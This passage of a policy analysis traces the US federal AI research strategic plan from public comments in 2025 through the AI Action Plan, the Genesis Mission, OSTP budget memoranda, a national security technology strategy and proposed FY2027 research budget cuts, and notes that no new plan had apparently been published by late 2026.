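Some respondents focused more on how people would use AI. MITRE organized its submission around "Grand Challenges", large problems that would bring together agencies, companies and universities. It suggested seven areas: biotechnology, semiconductors, energy, manufacturing, cybersecurity, national security and government services. It also proposed new Federal Frontier Labs, which would adapt commercial models for government work and train specialized ones on federal data, for example in health care or intelligence. MITRE thought the government could install the computing equipment they needed within 12 months of authorizing it.

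The case for these labs is strongest where the data is too sensitive to give to companies, and weaker in fields such as drug discovery and chip design, where companies already have strong reasons to invest. MITRE had an institutional interest in the proposal, since it runs federally funded research centers and suggested that such centers could serve as catalysts for the challenges.

Omaar wanted research that would help organizations choose between technical designs. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, was piloting an AI tool that gives diabetic veterans health information, using a model that looks up documents before it answers. If the agency decided that reliability mattered most, it would find many possible ways to improve it, such as better document searches, filters for invented facts or warnings when the system is unsure, but little research on which of these helps most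 in practice.

Omaar's other priority was data. Omaar thought the 2023 plan treated data as something that already existed and only needed sharing, when in many fields nobody had collected it. Omaar cited an estimate that developers could use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They can train models on model-generated text or images, but such data tends to leave out rare cases and can pass on factual errors. Replacing real data with it entirely can make a model's performance collapse. Omaar wanted research on how to mix real and generated data safely, and on better ways to collect real data in neglected areas such as education and public health.

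The National Education Association asked for more practical evidence on whether AI tools help students learn and how they affect teachers' workloads. It wanted school districts and universities to test tools in real classrooms, with teachers helping to design the tools and the research. It said that where good evidence was not yet available, schools should adopt a tool only on trial and agree in advance to stop using it if it didn't help. This is a stricter test than Omaar proposed, because a tool could be reliable and easy to use without improving education.

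The union also asked for research on bias by race, gender, language, disability and income, on privacy, on assistive technology for disabled students, and on models that use less energy. Some requests went beyond research. The union wanted federal standards on data governance, Business Roundtable wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure, and TechNet wanted the government to be able to buy AI more easily. A research plan could support studies of these questions, but Congress or the responsible agencies would have to change the rules.

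## What became of the new plan, July 2025 to December 2026

OSTP received its instructions for the new plan in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out on 23 July 2025, almost eight weeks after comments on the April notice closed. Three of its 103 recommendations concern the research plan:

- OSTP should lead the publication of a new plan "to guide Federal AI research investments".
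- The plan should give priority to theoretical, computational and experimental research that could lead to "new and transformative paradigms" in AI.
- The plan should also give priority to fundamental advances in interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and robustness (keeping it working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions).

None of the three has a deadline. The first appears among recommendations on open models and NAIRR, but the White House did not say that the research plan should favor open models.

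The second promise repeats the main theme of the April notice, that the government should fund basic research. The third is more specific than the notice, in which the NITRD office mentioned reliability and robustness only in general terms. The White House justified the third promise by saying that engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defense or wherever lives are at stake. It also recommended that the Pentagon's research agency start a program on the same three subjects, with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. This work therefore did not have to wait for the new plan.

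Several respondents had asked for much the same things. Anthropic and CNAS wanted research on interpretability, CNAS for nearly the same reason the White House gave, and IBM wanted alternatives to the transformer. The overlap doesn't show that their comments had any effect, since the 2023 plan already included research on explaining what AI systems do, and officials also had some 10,000 earlier comments to draw on.

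Other requests do not match any of the three promises. Partnership on AI had asked for grants on ethical, legal and societal questions, and the National Education Association had asked for research on bias and on whether AI helps students learn. The White House wanted research on how AI affects jobs, but it gave that task to the Department of Labor and did not connect it to the research plan. It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's risk-management framework, which the 2023 plan had used as a guide for evaluating AI.

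### No published plan

OSTP does not appear to have published the new plan by early December 2026, though the latest evidence dates from October. In early October the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, had menu links to the Action Plan, an education program and a student competition, but none to a research plan. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) presented the package of policies launched at a science summit on 8 October as science initiatives, not as a plan for AI research. If the law's three-year period runs from the publication of the 2023 plan, the update was by then several months overdue.

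Officials also had several good opportunities to mention the plan and did not. On 14 January 2026 Kratsios testified to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee at a hearing about the Action Plan. The committee had listed OSTP's coordination of the agencies among its key questions (House Science Committee, 2026). Kratsios did not mention the research plan in his written testimony. He summed up the Action Plan as an effort to clear obstacles for innovators, expand the energy supply and sell American AI to partner countries. He also praised the Genesis Mission, a new program to use AI in science, as the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo program.

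Kratsios returned to the House Science Committee in July for a hearing on the research budget. The staff's briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), describes both the Action Plan and the National AI Initiative Act, but not the strategic plan that the Act requires and the Action Plan promises. Several such omissions in a row, in documents about federal research and AI, are fairly good evidence that there was no new plan to cite, though one alone would mean little.

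In a new national security strategy for science and technology, OSTP promised more detailed plans for each technology on a list of critical ones, including AI, and was to coordinate them with the National Security Council. In August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) referred to "the AI plan OSTP still owes", meaning this security plan rather than the research plan. OSTP could in principle combine the two, but a security plan alone would not cover everything that Congress requires of the research plan.

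The Wilson Center, a policy research institute, audited the whole Action Plan. In the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), it sorted the 103 recommendations by their status on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The center did not discuss the research plan in its account of the results, but it found that the administration had done best on recommendations an agency could carry out by issuing a document. It had done less well on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreements with other parties. Publishing a research plan belongs to the first group, which makes the delay harder to explain.

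It seems more likely that the research plan was a low priority than that OSTP lacked the staff to write it, though a shortage of staff may have contributed. OSTP had 24 full-time positions in fiscal year 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, according to the House Science Committee. But in the year after the Action Plan, the office helped produce two budget memoranda, a long report on science policy and the security strategy.

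Some of what respondents wanted from the plan went ahead without it. NAIRR, the most common request, had served more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by the time of the audit, according to NSF figures that the Wilson Center cited. Thirteen agencies and 28 private contributors supplied its resources. CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect federal supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific datasets in a single platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OSTP coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, which also produced the earlier research plans.

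The House Science Committee said the department had made quick progress. The department signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropic organizations in December 2025, and in February 2026 it published 26 scientific and technical challenges in areas such as energy and national security. In March it invited applications for funding and set up two supporting projects, one to develop AI models for science and the other to provide secure shared computing.

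Genesis does part of what the new plan was meant to do, in some ways more forcefully, because it gives agencies a common goal, a lead department and shared facilities. It also uses AI to speed up discovery, an interest expressed in the April notice. However, it is mainly a program for using AI in other sciences, so it suits a chemist who trains a model to predict the properties of new materials better than a computer scientist who studies why such models fail in unfamiliar conditions.

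### Two budget memoranda

Each year OSTP and the White House budget office tell agencies which research to favor in their budget requests. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, Vought and Kratsios (2025) came close to carrying out that plan's promises in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*. They asked for fundamental research into "novel AI paradigms and computing architectures", including systems that need less data. They also listed interpretability, controllability, steerability, and robustness against attack, along with training datasets and better ways to evaluate AI.

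The next memorandum, of 21 July 2026, is much longer but narrower on AI. OSTP issued it as an annex to a report on reforming American science, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, told agencies to treat support for Genesis as a central priority. They wanted agencies to fund four things in particular:

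- research in which AI is a new instrument of discovery, and not just an aid to existing methods;
- large models that specialize in a scientific field;
- scientific data, including the negative results that researchers often discard;
- automated laboratories in which AI systems propose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

The memorandum does not mention interpretability or adversarial robustness. Kratsios and Vought may have left them out deliberately, since they wrote that Genesis should avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". AI companies fund interpretability research, though Anthropic had wanted public research on it as well. Or officials may have considered the previous year's guidance sufficient, or meant to cover these subjects elsewhere. Kratsios and Vought did ask for more basic research in mathematics and computer science,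 some of which could lead to new kinds of AI.

They said more about how to fund research. They encouraged grants of five years or more, "fast grants" that agencies would decide within a month, and prizes that attract at least three private dollars for each federal dollar. They also suggested testing advance market commitments. Kratsios had called for several of these methods in April 2025. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days to explain how they would adopt the new practices.

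These memoranda do the part of the new plan's job that is closest to spending, but their influence is limited. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the first would not directly influence federal spending, which Congress decides. Each memorandum also covers only one budget year. For example, a university group that began an interpretability project in response to the first would have found no mention of interpretability in the second. Officials can revise a multi-year plan too, but it would give researchers a firmer basis for work that takes longer than one budget cycle.

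### The security strategy

Interpretability reappeared a month later in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), whose appendix of critical technologies lists twelve subfields of AI and autonomy. Two of these are "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security". Others include robotics, multi-agent systems, and methods for next-generation AI such as continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its initial training. Under the strategy, agencies' research should include "a dedicated focus on maintaining U.S. leadership" in the listed areas.

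This matches the content of the Action Plan's third promise more closely than anything since the first budget memorandum. It also overlaps with several responses to the April notice. For example, R Street had recommended persistent identifiers for AI agents, and the list includes ways to identify and authenticate them. The list omits open models, as The Next Web pointed out, even though the administration had encouraged them in the Action Plan. The omission proves little, because the White House described the subfields as examples, not a complete list.

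The strategy covers only national security and gives little detail about what research to do. An agency cannot tell from a heading such as "Interpretability and control" whether to study small models in detail or build practical tools for monitoring large ones, or how to measure success. OSTP and the National Security Council may answer such questions in the follow-on plan for AI. Even then, a hospital or school that wants to understand an AI system would have no obvious place in a plan about military advantage and defense of the homeland.

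None of the AI priorities in the Genesis order, the two memoranda or the security strategy covers ethical and legal questions, bias or the effects of AI on society. The closest is the security strategy's entry on privacy-preserving machine learning. By law, the research plan must address ethical questions, legal questions and bias, and set metrics for agencies' work. Genesis has a measurable goal, doubling scientific productivity, but that would show how much AI had helped other sciences, not how much researchers had learned about AI.

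### More money for AI in a smaller budget

On 22 July 2026, the day after the second memorandum, Kratsios announced that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. The program had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Kratsios told a House hearing that day that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Kovac did not say how many years the $5 billion would cover, so it is hard to compare with annual budgets or to tell how much of it was new.

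The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NSF especially deeply, reducing its regular budget by 54.7 percent, from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion. AI would receive $655.2 million, about a sixth of that reduced budget, but the House Science Committee noted that this was less than NSF had planned to spend on AI in 2025. NSF expected to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. By contrast, CAISI's budget would rise by about $16 million, to $27 million. Its parent agency's total budget would fall by more than half, largely because one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026 would end. Congress can reject the request.

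If Congress agreed to the cuts, they could also weaken the Genesis Mission. The Computing Research Association had pointed out in 2025 that AI depends on other sciences. The White House had similarly argued in the Action Plan that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments.
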